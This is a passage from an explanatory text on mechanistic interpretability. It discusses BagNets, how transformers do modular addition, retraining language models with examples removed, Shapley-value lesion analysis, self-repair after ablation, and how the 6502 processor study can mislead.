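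Shared parts can still belong to a real mechanism, since a model may use the same operation for several tasks. Li and Subramani mention earlier research in which 78% of the attention heads in GPT-2 medium's John-and-Mary circuit were also used in a task about coloured objects. The low consistency of neuron circuits may be harmless too, if different neurons do the same job for different names or numbers. But an explanation still has to specify what the parts compute and how they work together, because a list of parts doesn't distinguish one task from another.

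The hand-built circuit in GPT-2 small does include such claims, and Li and Subramani didn't test it. They removed automatically selected circuits from other models rather than running those circuits alone. A defender can also point out that an explanation doesn't have to reproduce every detail. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) describes the field's aim as finding algorithms that are "faithful simplifications" of what a network does. By that standard, Wang and colleagues can reasonably claim that their 26 heads, with the MLP blocks intact and a name already expected, account for most of GPT-2 small's average preference for "Mary" over "John".

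## Building a simpler case

The circuit for John and Mary is hard to check because nobody knows the right explanation of GPT-2 small beforehand. Researchers can study a simpler case instead. They can build a model that is incapable of most strategies, train a small network on a task whose mathematics they know, retrain a model without the examples that are thought to have taught it something, or plant a mechanism in a model and look for it. These experiments give clearer answers, but about a different network from the one the researchers originally wanted to explain.

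### Networks that see only small patches

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built image classifiers that can't use the arrangement of a picture's parts. They started from ResNet-50 and shrank most of its 3 × 3 filters to 1 × 1. The 3 × 3 filters combine neighbouring positions at successive layers, so features in ResNet-50's last layer depend on large areas of the picture. In the new networks, called BagNets, each feature in the last layer depends on a square only 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide, in a picture of 224 × 224 pixels.

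A BagNet calculates how strongly each patch points to each class, then averages over the patches:

*logit of a class = average over all patches of the evidence for that class*

A network that averages the evidence from image patches gives the same result whatever order the patches are in. Brendel and Bethge point out that a picture of five loose wheels would give such a network more evidence for "bike" than an ordinary photograph of a bicycle.

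Top-5 accuracy counts an answer as correct if the right label is among the network's five highest-scoring labels. By this measure, the BagNet scored 80.5% with 17-pixel patches, about the same as AlexNet, and 87.6% with 33-pixel patches, each about 2% of the picture. The exact strength of the evidence hardly mattered. Reducing each patch's evidence for a class to 0 or 1, with a suitable threshold, kept accuracy within 3–4% of normal.

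A BagNet's decisions are easy to inspect because the evidence from every patch is available. The evidence for the tench, a large fish, often came from fingers in front of a greenish background, since people in these photographs tend to hold up their catch. The network identified book jackets by the text on the cover, so it confused them with T-shirts and websites.

These scores show that a network can do well on ImageNet without using the arrangement of parts, but not that ordinary networks ignore it. Similarly, a high score from a hypothesis-only baseline doesn't show that other models ignore the premise. Brendel and Bethge therefore compared BagNets with ordinary networks directly.

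A BagNet adds up evidence from separate parts of an image, and one comparison tested whether other networks do the same. Suppose masking a bicycle's front wheel lowers a BagNet's bicycle logit by 2, and masking the rear wheel does the same. If the wheels are far enough apart, masking both must lower the logit by 4. In a network that needs to see only one wheel, masking one might not change the logit, while masking both might lower it a great deal. VGG-16 behaved much like a BagNet in this test, with few interactions between parts more than 30 pixels apart. Deeper and more accurate networks had stronger interactions.

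In another test, the researchers masked the 100 small squares a method ranked most important, about 13% of the picture, and measured the probability the network still assigned to its original answer. They compared rankings from a BagNet with rankings from four standard methods, which had full access to the network under test. A lower probability means a better ranking.

| Network under test | Best of the four standard methods (%) | BagNet with 17-pixel patches (%) |
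|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 16.2 | 15.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 37.9 | 26.3 |
| DenseNet-169 | 42.3 | 32.6 |
| ResNet-152 | 47.9 | 37.1 |

The BagNet was better at locating the image regions each network depended on than methods that used the network's internals. But two networks can depend on the same region for different reasons. A dog's face would be important both to a network that recognises eyes and noses separately and to one that recognises how they fit together.

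Brendel and Bethge also scrambled pictures with software that preserves certain statistics of a network's hidden activations. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, though many of the pictures became very hard for people to recognise. However, the method favours VGG-16 and doesn't work for ResNets or DenseNets.

So VGG-16 probably works much like a BagNet, and the deeper networks less so. This fits the earlier evidence that older ImageNet networks depend heavily on local detail (see "Setting two cues against each other"), but we shouldn't extend the conclusion to newer models that recognise whole shapes.

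### Adding on a clock face

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, simplified the task instead. They trained a transformer with one layer, four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. This is called modular addition, and it works like the hours on a clock, where a three-hour meeting that starts at 10 ends at 1. There are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, so the researchers could train the network on 30% of them and test it on all the others.

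The network places the numbers around a circle, so that adding two numbers means adding two angles. It represents each number *a* by cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), where *w* is a fixed angle per step. It then combines the two numbers using these identities:

*cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) × cos(wb) − sin(wa) × sin(wb)*

*sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) × cos(wb) + cos(wa) × sin(wb)*

Finally, it gives every possible answer *c* a score:

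*cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) × cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) × sin(wc)*

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the right answer.

An ordinary clock has 12 numbers, so *w* is 30°. To add 8 and 6:

1. The 8 is at 240°, with a cosine of −0.5 and a sine of −0.87. The 6 is at 180°, with a cosine of −1 and a sine of 0.
2. The cosine of the sum is (−0.5) × (−1) − (−0.87) × 0 = 0.5. The sine is (−0.87) × (−1) + (−0.5) × 0 = 0.87. These belong to an angle of 60°, which is 2 on the clock.
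3. The answer 2 scores 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.87 × 0.87, or 1 after rounding. The answer 3, at 90°, scores 0.87, and the answer 8, on the opposite side, scores −1.

With 113 numbers on a circle, neighbouring points are so close that the second-best answer would score 0.998, against 1 for the right answer. The network uses several circles, each with a different step angle, which widens this gap. Nanda and colleagues found five, with steps of 14/113, 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 and 52/113 of a full turn. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the next number up about −2, because it is far from the right answer on four of the five circles.

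### Removing the frequencies

Much of the evidence for this account came from fitting formulas to weights and activations. For example, a weighted sum of the five cosine scores accounted for 95% of the variation in the logits. The researchers then used ablation to test whether the network depended on these patterns. They broke the logits down into waves of different frequencies. Removing any of the five key frequencies greatly increased the loss, while removing any other frequency did no harm. When they removed everything except the key frequencies, the loss fell by 70%.

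They also intervened on the MLP's activations. Ten directions in those activations, a cosine and a sine for each of five frequencies, should contain all the information used to compute the output. The intact network's loss was about 0.00000024.

| Intervention on the MLP's activations | Loss |
|---|---|
| Keep only the ten directions | 0.00000012 |
| Remove only the ten directions | 5.27 |
| Replace 433 of the 512 neurons with fitted formulas | 0.00000025 |

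Without the ten directions, the network did worse than if it had given all 113 answers the same probability, which would result in a loss of 4.73. These directions are therefore necessary, and they are sufficient for the last step, from the MLP's activations to the answer. The improvement from keeping only these directions has no practical value, because the network already gave the right answer a probability above 99.9999%, but it suggests that the rest was noise or leftovers from earlier in training.

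The frequencies also reveal a change that accuracy hides. The network fitted its training sums early, but its accuracy on new sums stayed low for thousands of passes through the training set and reached nearly 100% only after about 10,000. This sudden late improvement is called **grokking**. Nanda and colleagues went back to saved versions of the network and measured two losses:

- The *restricted loss* is the loss when only the key frequencies remain. It began to fall well before performance on new sums improved.
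- The *excluded loss* is the loss on the training sums when the key frequencies are missing. It rose over the same period, so the network was coming to depend on the circles even for sums it had already memorised.

The general method therefore developed gradually alongside the memorised answers. Accuracy on new sums rose only later, as the network lost the memorised answers. The researchers attribute this to weight decay, which keeps shrinking the weights during training. Without it or a similar pressure, their networks didn't grok.

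### The clock and the pizza

A complete explanation of one network can fail for another trained on the same sums. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks on addition with 59 numbers and found a second algorithm, which they call the Pizza. Both algorithms place the numbers on circles. The algorithm described above, which they call the Clock, has to multiply coordinates, while the Pizza only has to average them to find the point halfway between the two numbers.

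On a 12-hour clock, the halfway points for all pairs that add up to 2 are on one line through the centre, running from 1 o'clock to 7 o'clock. The pairs that add up to 3 are on another line, and so on. The network can find the answer from the line, using absolute values to treat its two halves alike. The method fails if the two numbers are opposite each other, because the halfway point is then the centre, which is on every line. For one circle, the score of an answer is

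*Pizza score = |cos(w(a − b) ÷ 2)| × Clock score*

| Sum | Clock score of the answer 2 | Pizza score of the answer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 + 6 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 5 + 9 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 + 10 | 1 | 0 |

The two algorithms should therefore produce different logits, even when both networks get every sum right. Zhong and colleagues compared a standard transformer with one whose attention was constant, so its heads could not adjust to the input. The right answer's logit depended strongly on the difference between the two numbers in the constant-attention network, as the Pizza algorithm predicts, but not in the standard one.

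They then kept only one circle in each network's number representations. In the constant-attention network, the Pizza formula then accounted for about 99% of the variation in the logits, and the Clock formula for about 75%. This network's accuracy was 32.8% overall and zero for particular differences between the numbers. Its accuracy rose to 91.4% with three circles, since numbers that are opposite on one circle needn't be opposite on another. The standard network reached 100% with three circles.

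Zhong and colleagues also varied how much of the normal attention a network kept. Networks that kept little mostly used the Pizza and networks that kept more used the Clock, with a fairly sharp change between the two.

*Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) describes circular number representations as a robust regularity across studies of modular addition, citing Zhong and colleagues among others. But in Zhong and colleagues' main experiments, only 34% of the one-layer networks met their strict standard for circularity. The share was between 6% and 12% for networks with two to four layers. Some of the other networks arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and the researchers left most of these unexplained.

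### Two algorithms or one?

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, deny that the Clock and the Pizza are different algorithms. They group together all the neurons that use the same frequency and study the shape that the group's activations form over every possible sum. They assume that the input to each neuron is roughly one wave in *a* plus one wave in *b*:

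*input to a neuron = cos(wa + p) + cos(wb + q)*

If the shifts *p* and *q* are equal for each neuron, the group encodes only two numbers, the coordinates of the halfway point (up to a factor of 2), and the shape is the Pizza's disc. If *p* and *q* are unrelated, the group encodes the positions of *a* and *b* separately, and the shape is a torus, like the surface of a doughnut. Under these assumptions, the shape can't be the Clock's circle.

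The researchers then measured the shifts in hundreds of trained networks and found that they were nearly equal both in networks with constant attention and in networks with normal attention. In the network that Zhong and colleagues had published as an example of the Clock, two dimensions accounted for over 99% of the variation in a group of neurons, and the points formed a disc.

This is good evidence that the two networks' neurons receive similar information, but the networks' outputs still differ. One measure is near 0 when the right answer's logit depends almost entirely on the difference between the numbers. The Pizza example scored 0.17 on this measure and the Clock example scored 0.85. A theory that both use the same algorithm still has to explain that gap.

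The groups disagree partly because they describe algorithms at different levels of detail. The description "place the numbers on circles and combine them" fits both networks, while the more detailed "multiply the coordinates" may fit neither. Researchers still disagree even though these networks are small enough to test on every possible input.

### Retraining without the examples

A researcher can test whether a model needed certain examples to learn something by deleting them from the training text and training again. Misra and Mahowald did this in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena* (2024) for phrases like "a beautiful five days", which are odd because "a" normally goes with a singular noun and the adjective normally comes after the number.

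Misra and Mahowald used a training text of 100 million words, about as much language as a person might encounter while growing up. They found 2,448 such phrases, in about 0.02% of the utterances, and removed them. They then repeated other text to keep the total length the same and trained small transformers from three seeds.

The test compared a correct phrase with four faulty versions: "a five beautiful days", "beautiful five days", "a five days" and "a beautiful days". A common phrase would have an unfair advantage if its words were simply frequent, so the score corrects for this:

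*score = log(probability from the model ÷ probability from word frequencies alone) ÷ length*

The model had to score the correct phrase above all four faulty ones.

| What the training text contained | Phrases in the test | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All the original phrases | "a beautiful five days" | About 70 |
| None of them | "a beautiful five days" | 47 |
| "five beautiful a days" in their place | "a beautiful five days" | About 43 |
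| "five beautiful a days" in their place | "five beautiful a days" | 37 |

The deleted phrases had helped, but the models learned a good deal without them. When a scrambled word order replaced the real one throughout the text, the models still did better on the real order, which they had never seen, than on the scrambled one. Simple models that only count sequences of two or four words scored 0%.

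Each correct phrase is compared with four others, so if the five scores were in random order, it would come first 20% of the time. Misra and Mahowald give chance as 6.25%, the probability of winning four coin tosses in a row. That treats the comparisons as independent, although the same correct phrase is in all four. The models' 47% is well above both figures.

An imperfect search is a more serious threat, because any phrases it missed could have taught the models the pattern. The search found 17 of 18 phrases in a final sample labelled by hand. To test how much missed phrases could matter, the researchers assumed they had missed 300 and trained models on text with about that many scrambled phrases. The conclusions didn't change. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) uses a broad filter for a similar experiment, even though it will delete some harmless sentences,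 and includes a manual check of a sample of what is left.

The models had probably learned the unseen construction from related phrases, such as "a few days is all we need", which also treats a plural as a single quantity. Removing such phrases as well made the construction less probable, by 36.5% on average. Removing an equal amount of other text had a much smaller effect, so the cause wasn't just a smaller training set.

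### Form, meaning and facts

A model can learn a construction's form without learning its meaning. *Unpacking Let Alone* (2025) describes similar experiments with sentences such as "He can't walk, let alone run". Models trained on about as much text as a person encounters became sensitive to the construction's grammatical rules. But they scored 4.9% on a test of its meaning, where a model that understood it should score near 100%. The paper's filtering experiments removed "let alone" from the training text, and some also removed related comparisons such as "more than".

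The same method works for facts. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) removes facts from a model's Persian training text but keeps them in English, to measure how much the model transfers between languages. As a control, it also removes text at random, and it attributes the drop in recall to the missing facts rather than the smaller amount of text. It also suggests that repeatedly seeing a person or place in neutral Persian sentences might weaken what a model has learned in English. If so, what researchers leave in place of deleted facts matters, much as the replacement matters when they ablate a component.

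In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) extended these experiments to up to 5.6 billion tokens of training text. They tested facts and four kinds of grammatical rule, including the one that makes "The boy hurt himself" correct and "The boy hurt herself" wrong. For each, they trained one model on all the text and another with the relevant sentences removed. Comparing the two models let them test **influence functions**, which estimate how removing a training example would change a model, without retraining it each time. The examples these methods ranked highest were relevant on average but didn't always contain the rule or fact being tested. Researchers can therefore use influence functions to find candidates for removal, but they still need to retrain the model to confirm the effect.

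Sindlinger and colleagues also cite a result that makes the success with "a beautiful five days" less certain. In 2024, Oba and colleagues put made-up words into training text. Some models were trained on text that used such a word in the construction being tested, and others on text where it appeared only in sentences that gave indirect evidence. The models learned from the direct examples but failed to generalise from the indirect ones. Sindlinger and colleagues ask whether models trained on filtered text have generalised or have used leftover word combinations that keep their scores modestly above chance. The scrambled-order control makes the second explanation less likely for Misra and Mahowald's phrases, but it can't rule out every such combination.

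### Planting a known mechanism

A researcher who builds the mechanism into a network can check a discovery method against the correct answer, which nobody could do in an ordinary language model because its mechanism isn't known in advance. Suppose a network has 100 components and ten of them implement the mechanism. A method selects 20 components, including eight of the ten. It has found 80% of the mechanism, but 60% of its selection is wrong. Choosing 20 at random would find two of the ten on average, so the method is useful but far from reliable.

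Lindner and colleagues' Tracr (2023) is a compiler that turns a short program, written in a special language, into the weights of a transformer that runs it. These networks are unnaturally tidy because their weights come from a program rather than from training. Gupta and colleagues' InterpBench (2024) is closer to real conditions because it contains transformers trained so that chosen components carry out a chosen algorithm and the rest have no effect on the answer. There is little reason to expect a method that fails on these models to work elsewhere, and one that succeeds may still fail on ordinary trained networks.

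The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, published in 2025 by Mueller and colleagues, compares methods on several models, including ordinary language models. The best methods for finding circuits either estimated effects from gradients or learned which parts to switch off. Distributed alignment search was best at finding a particular variable, while features from sparse autoencoders did no better than plain neurons. The ordinary models have no planted answer to check against, so a method's score on them measures how well its selection predicts the effects of interventions.

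BagNets can serve the same purpose for methods that mark the important parts of a picture. The evidence a BagNet takes from each patch is known exactly, and Brendel and Bethge suggest checking these methods against that evidence. Researchers can also plant a cue in the training data, as in the experiment with blue squares on aeroplanes. They then know which cue the network could have learned, but they still have to find out which components use it.

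### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

Researchers who simulate their data also know the answer in advance, because they chose the rule that generated the data. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on orbits simulated using Newton's law of gravity, and it learned to predict them well. They then adapted the model to new tasks that depend on the same law, such as predicting the force on a planet. If the model had learned the law, it should have needed only a little further training to predict the forces correctly, but its predictions did not follow Newton's law. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model had learned shortcuts specific to its original task.

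A model can predict an orbit without encoding anything about forces. Planets move in ellipses, so the model could extend the curve traced by earlier positions, much as astronomers could describe planets' paths before Newton explained them. The result is therefore a good counterexample to the idea that a model must encode the underlying law to predict accurately.

It is weaker evidence that the model contains nothing like the law. Adapting a model shows what it most readily learns next, which also depends on how it is trained and on which examples. The new task must also be possible with the available information. A planet's path shows its acceleration but hardly reveals its mass, and force is mass times acceleration, so anyone who repeats the test has to make sure the masses are available or ask only for accelerations.

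### From small networks to language models

Modular addition may help explain how a language model adds 27 and 35, because part of that sum is modular. The last digits, 7 and 5, add up to 12, so the answer ends in 2. If the digits 0 to 9 are spaced evenly around a circle, starting with 0 at 0°, then 7 is at 252° and 5 is at 180°. These angles add up to 432°, which is 72° past a full turn, the position of 2.

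Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, argue that several medium-sized language models represent numbers on a helix, which combines circles with a straight line for the number's size, and add them using a version of the Clock. Nikankin and colleagues (2024) reached a different conclusion in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. They found many neurons that each respond to a simple pattern, such as an answer within a certain range or a number with a certain last digit. No single neuron can add, but together they favour the right answer. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics".

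The two descriptions overlap. If a neuron responds to every number ending in 5, its response repeats every ten numbers, so the neuron is both a simple heuristic and part of a pattern on a circle. The disagreement is over whether the parts form one general procedure. A researcher could test this by replacing only the last-digit part of the representation of 27 with that of 24. If the model adds on a circle, the last digit of its answer should change from 2 to 9, and similar swaps should work equally well for all other numbers. If it uses a loose collection of heuristics, the swaps should succeed for some numbers and fail for others.

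Existing ablations don't show whether a language model does arithmetic with heuristics or a precise rotation. Merullo and colleagues damaged a model's arithmetic by removing rarely used directions from its weights, but those directions could contain either heuristics or a rotation that is useful for few texts.

Even small transformers don't always add on circles. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) cites work by Quirke and Barez on networks that add numbers with several digits, handling each digit position in a separate stream and using different algorithms for different positions. Writing the sum as digits changes what the network has to learn, so the clock explains at most part of how a language model adds. Without further experiments, it also can't explain why GPT-4 did so badly in base 9.

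A small case is more useful if it predicts something that researchers can then check in larger models. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, studied a small network that learned 32 tasks at once. Each task had many features, and the network had room for only some of them. They proved that the best choice is to keep the features with the highest utility:

*utility of a feature = how often its task occurs × how much the feature contributes to that task*

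Suppose one task makes up 90% of the examples and another 10%, and each has one feature that contributes 4 and one that contributes 1. Multiplying by frequency gives the common task's features utilities of 3.6 and 0.9, and the rare task's features 0.4 and 0.1. A network with room for two features should learn only the common task's. With room for a third, it should also learn the rare task's main feature.

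In the experiments, small networks briefly learned a rare task each time they saw it, then lost it while training on the common tasks. Larger networks retained more of it until they saw it again.

Huang and colleagues then trained language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with new tasks at chosen frequencies. Only the larger models learned the tasks that were both rare and complex. Their activations also contained more of the tasks' features, and training on one task interfered less with the others. These two measurements make the agreement more convincing than task scores alone would, because many theories predict that larger models score higher.

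The same finding limits what researchers can rule out by studying a small model. If a small language model has no mechanism for a rare kind of problem, a larger one trained on the same text may still have it, because the small model may have used all its capacity for more common tasks.

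## Reading a null or surprising result

When an ablation has no effect, another component may be doing the same job. Take a network that answers correctly as long as either of two components, A and B, is working:

| Components working | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| A and B | 100 |
| Only A | 100 |
| Only B | 100 |
| Neither | 0 |

Single ablations wrongly clear both components. Removing both together, a **joint ablation**, exposes the mistake.

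### Dividing the credit

The **Shapley value** comes from game theory, where it divides a group's result fairly among its members. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, compare the problem to splitting an office's energy bill between people who use different amounts. For the components of a network, the calculation is:

1. Remove all the components.
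2. Put them back one at a time, in some order, and note how much each one changes the score when it returns.
3. Do this for every possible order and average the changes for each component.

A and B can return in two orders. Whichever returns first raises the score from 0 to 1, and the other then adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives each a Shapley value of (1 + 0) ÷ 2 = 1/2. Shapley values always add up to the difference between the scores of the intact network and one with every component removed, which is 1 here, whereas the effects of the single ablations add up to 0.

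Now suppose that the network needs both components. Whichever returns second gets all the credit, so the values are again 1/2 each. Like the average effects in the cow table, Shapley values alone can't distinguish "either is enough" from "it takes both". Fakhar and Hilgetag therefore also calculate an interaction:

*interaction = value of A and B treated as one unit − value of A with B removed − value of B with A removed*

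If either is enough, this is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, which indicates redundancy. If both are needed, it is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1.

The drawback is that every extra component doubles the number of combinations to test. The 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small have about 2 × 10^43 combinations. Researchers therefore average over a random sample of ablation orders, but even 1,000 orders of 144 heads require about 144,000 ablations. Testing only pairs of heads takes 10,296 joint ablations but misses any job that three heads can each do alone.

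### Less damage from a bigger lesion

Fakhar and Hilgetag tried both approaches on a network of 19 neurons that played the arcade game Space Invaders. The network scored 337 points on average, compared with 148 for random moves and 1,652 for people. They silenced every neuron and cut every connection one at a time, then estimated Shapley values from 1,000 random orders.

Silencing neuron 0, which disabled all 11 of its connections, did no noticeable harm. But cutting just one of those connections, a loop from the neuron back to itself, did more damage than cutting any other connection in the network.

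Neuron 0 turned out to be the output for "no action". An input neuron excites it, and the loop holds it down. Without the loop, neuron 0 overpowers the other outputs and the player freezes. Cutting the excitatory connection as well restores the performance. In simplified form, with 1 for normal play and 0 for freezing:

| Loop | Excitation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Working | Working | 1 |
| Removed | Working | 0 |
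| Working | Removed | 1 |
| Removed | Removed | 1 |

Removing only the excitation changes nothing, so it looks irrelevant. But its Shapley value is −1/2, because restoring it before the loop lowers the score by 1 and restoring it after the loop has no effect. The loop's value is 1/2. In the real network, the excitatory connection also seemed unimportant when tested alone but had a large negative Shapley value.

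Whether single-lesion results are biased, as Fakhar and Hilgetag say, depends on the question. A single lesion correctly shows what would happen if only neuron 0 failed. A Shapley value averages over networks with many other parts missing, which don't occur in normal use. It also doesn't show what a component does. Neuron 0 had the highest value of all the neurons, but the researchers had to examine its activity and connections to find out why.

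They also found that agreement between two measures can be misleading. Lesions that most changed the correlations between neurons' activities also tended to lower the score most, which seemed to confirm the single-lesion ranking, but these changes were unrelated to the Shapley values. Both measures came from removing one part at a time, so neither could show how the effect of removing a part depends on which other parts are present.

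### How language models compensate

In the example with A and B, each component does the same thing whether or not the other is present. Language models also show **self-repair**, in which later components change what they do within the same run when an earlier one is missing.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured how later layers compensate when a layer is removed. They used 1,209 prompts about facts and a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, and compared two numbers for each layer. The **direct effect** is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's answer. The **total effect** is how far that logit falls when the researcher replaces the layer's output and lets the later layers react. In most layers the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although we would expect it to be at least as large, since removing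 a layer might also disrupt later ones.

The later layers were making up for the loss. In one example, the researchers ablated attention layer 18, and attention layer 20 then contributed more to the answer. Late MLP layers, which often lower the logit of the model's preferred answer, also lowered it less. When the ablated layer was in the middle of the network, these changes together reversed about 70% of the drop in the logit.

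Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found self-repair for single attention heads too, in several families of models and on ordinary text. They define it as

*self-repair = change in the right answer's logit − change in the head's direct effect*

For example, if a head adds 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

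Part of it comes from a rescaling step. Before a transformer computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a measure of the stream's overall size. Suppose the components contribute a total of 10 to the right answer and the divisor is 2, so that the logit is 5. A head that supplies 1 of the 10 has a direct effect of 0.5. Removing the head also tends to shrink the stream. If the divisor falls to 1.9, the new logit is 9 ÷ 1.9 = 4.74, a drop of 0.26 instead of 0.5, although no other component has reacted. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they treat this as only a rough guide. (They also describe the figure as 30% of the self-repair, which would be a different quantity unless the repair were complete.)

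Another part of the compensation comes from neurons that normally cancel some of the head's effect. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. A few neurons often account for much of this effect. In Llama-7B, one of the 11,008 neurons in the last MLP layer made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases tested. But which neurons compensate varies with the text. When Rushing and Nanda ablated a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the ten largest compensators on more than 16% of the tokens.

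Self-repair is also irregular. For the same head, it ranged from almost nothing on some tokens to more than the head's direct effect on others, so removing the head sometimes improved the prediction. A researcher therefore can't correct an ablation by assuming that self-repair hides a fixed share of the damage. Rushing and Nanda think that the most important heads will usually still stand out, because heads vary so much in importance, but that researchers may misjudge borderline ones.

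Nobody knows why models self-repair after ablation. Wang and colleagues suggested that dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, might cause it, but Chinchilla also self-repairs and was trained without dropout. Rushing and Nanda discuss the idea that each layer reduces whatever error is left, so a later head does a job only if an earlier one hasn't already done it. In support of this, they found that backup name movers in GPT-2 began to copy names when given the input that the normal name movers receive. But they also noticed that induction heads don't seem to benefit from self-repair.

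### Does a backup switch on?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that what looks like a backup switching on is really an opponent letting go. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for just over half of the preference for the right answer. The researchers changed these neurons' activations in steps and measured how much various later parts contributed to that preference. On their scale, λ is 1 for the normal activation, −1 for the activation on a matching statement with the opposite answer, and 0 for the midpoint. Within this range, the contribution of most later parts was close to a straight line:

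*contribution = baseline + slope × λ*

Suppose the baseline is 0.2 and the slope is −1. In the normal run (λ = 1), the later part contributes 0.2 − 1 = −0.8, which counts against the right answer. It contributes 0.2 at the midpoint (λ = 0) and 1.2 at λ = −1. A researcher who compared only the first and last of these runs would think that a backup had switched on, although the baseline and slope never changed.

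Of the 81 later parts they tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these slopes were negative. Lines fitted to three values of λ also predicted the contributions at two values in between, with a median error of 9% of each part's range. This is good evidence against a backup that switches on at a threshold, but weaker evidence that self-repair has a single explanation, because the main experiments used one task and the researchers chose parts whose output favoured or suppressed words related to truth. They also tested GPT-2 small on the sentences about John and Mary, where seven of the ten heads they could test followed the rule, all with negative slopes.

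*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes both kinds of response in Pythia-410M. As researchers removed ten heads one at a time, backup heads contributed more, and heads that had been suppressing the answer suppressed it less. The backups didn't respond when researchers cut only the direct connections to them from the removed heads, so their response must depend at least partly on other routes.

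Dose size also helps explain why measurements of self-repair differ. The component in the earlier example normally outputs 4.9 or 5.1, so setting it to zero puts it 50 times as far from the midpoint as usual. Later parts of the model may react to such a large dose in ways they never would to ordinary inputs.

### Finding the backups

The name movers in GPT-2 small are an example of how to follow up a null result. When Gong, Lu and colleagues repeated the removal of all three in *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), the logit difference between the names fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight known backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

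Those backups were already known. To find unknown ones, Gong and colleagues measure how much more a head matters once the name movers are gone:

*growth = effect of removing the head after the name movers are gone − effect of removing it from the intact model*

This requires only two ablations per head. When the other 141 heads were ranked by growth, a randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94.1% of the time. The best method that used only the intact model scored 66.5%. As a control, the researchers removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, and the figure fell to 40%, so the method wasn't just detecting heads that matter in any damaged network.

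They then removed the name movers again but held the backups at the activations they had in the intact model. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57, so the change in the backups had partly compensated for the removal. This **freezing** test also separates self-repair from redundancy. Freezing B increases the damage from removing A if B has to change to make up for A, but makes no difference if B always supplies the same information as A.

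The evidence for other groups of heads is weaker. Growth correlated positively with measured repair in 11 of 12 further tests, but the average rank correlation was only 0.123. A high growth score is a reason to test a head by freezing or removing it, but it doesn't prove that the head is a backup.

### The Donkey Kong transistor

A clear ablation result can also be easy to misread. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied methods from neuroscience to a device that engineers fully understand. They simulated the MOS 6502, a processor from early home computers and game consoles, disabled its transistors one at a time, and checked whether it could still start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Some of the others stopped only one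 game, so somebody might wrongly call one of them a "Donkey Kong transistor".

Jonas and Kording describe this finding as "grossly misleading", because transistors form simple circuits, such as adders, that aren't specific to any game. Donkey Kong does need the transistor and the other two games don't, but it's a mistake to conclude that the transistor's job is specific to Donkey Kong. A fourth game might need it too. Researchers could make the same mistake with a neuron that seems specific to one of six tasks. Jonas and Kording suggest that the lesions would have been more informative if the processor had repeated a single mathematical operation. Researchers follow much the same advice when they test a language model on a narrow task, such as choosing between two names.

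It doesn't follow that neural networks have no task-specific parts. The processor reads each game's instructions from memory, so the difference between Donkey Kong and Pitfall isn't in the transistors. A neural network's learned behaviour is in its weights, and training could produce a part that serves only one task. Experiments are needed to find out whether it has.

McGrath and colleagues point out that researchers can read every activation in a neural network and replace any of them, which neuroscientists can't do with a brain. This access allows more informative experiments than disabling parts, but it doesn't guarantee understanding, since Jonas and Kording had it too in their simulation. Suppose the simulated processor is adding 2 and 3. A researcher could replace the signals for 3 with signals recorded when the second number was 4, and check whether the result changes from 5 to 6.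 If similar swaps work for other numbers, the results are strong evidence that the circuit adds.

The difficulty is knowing what to swap. Engineers know which of the processor's signals represent a number, but researchers have to find out which parts of a neural network do, and several answers may seem to fit.

### One network, 45,543 explanations

For *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, researchers trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute XOR. The output should be 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. There is more than one way to work this out:

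- Check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1.
- Check whether the first is 1 and the second 0, or the reverse.

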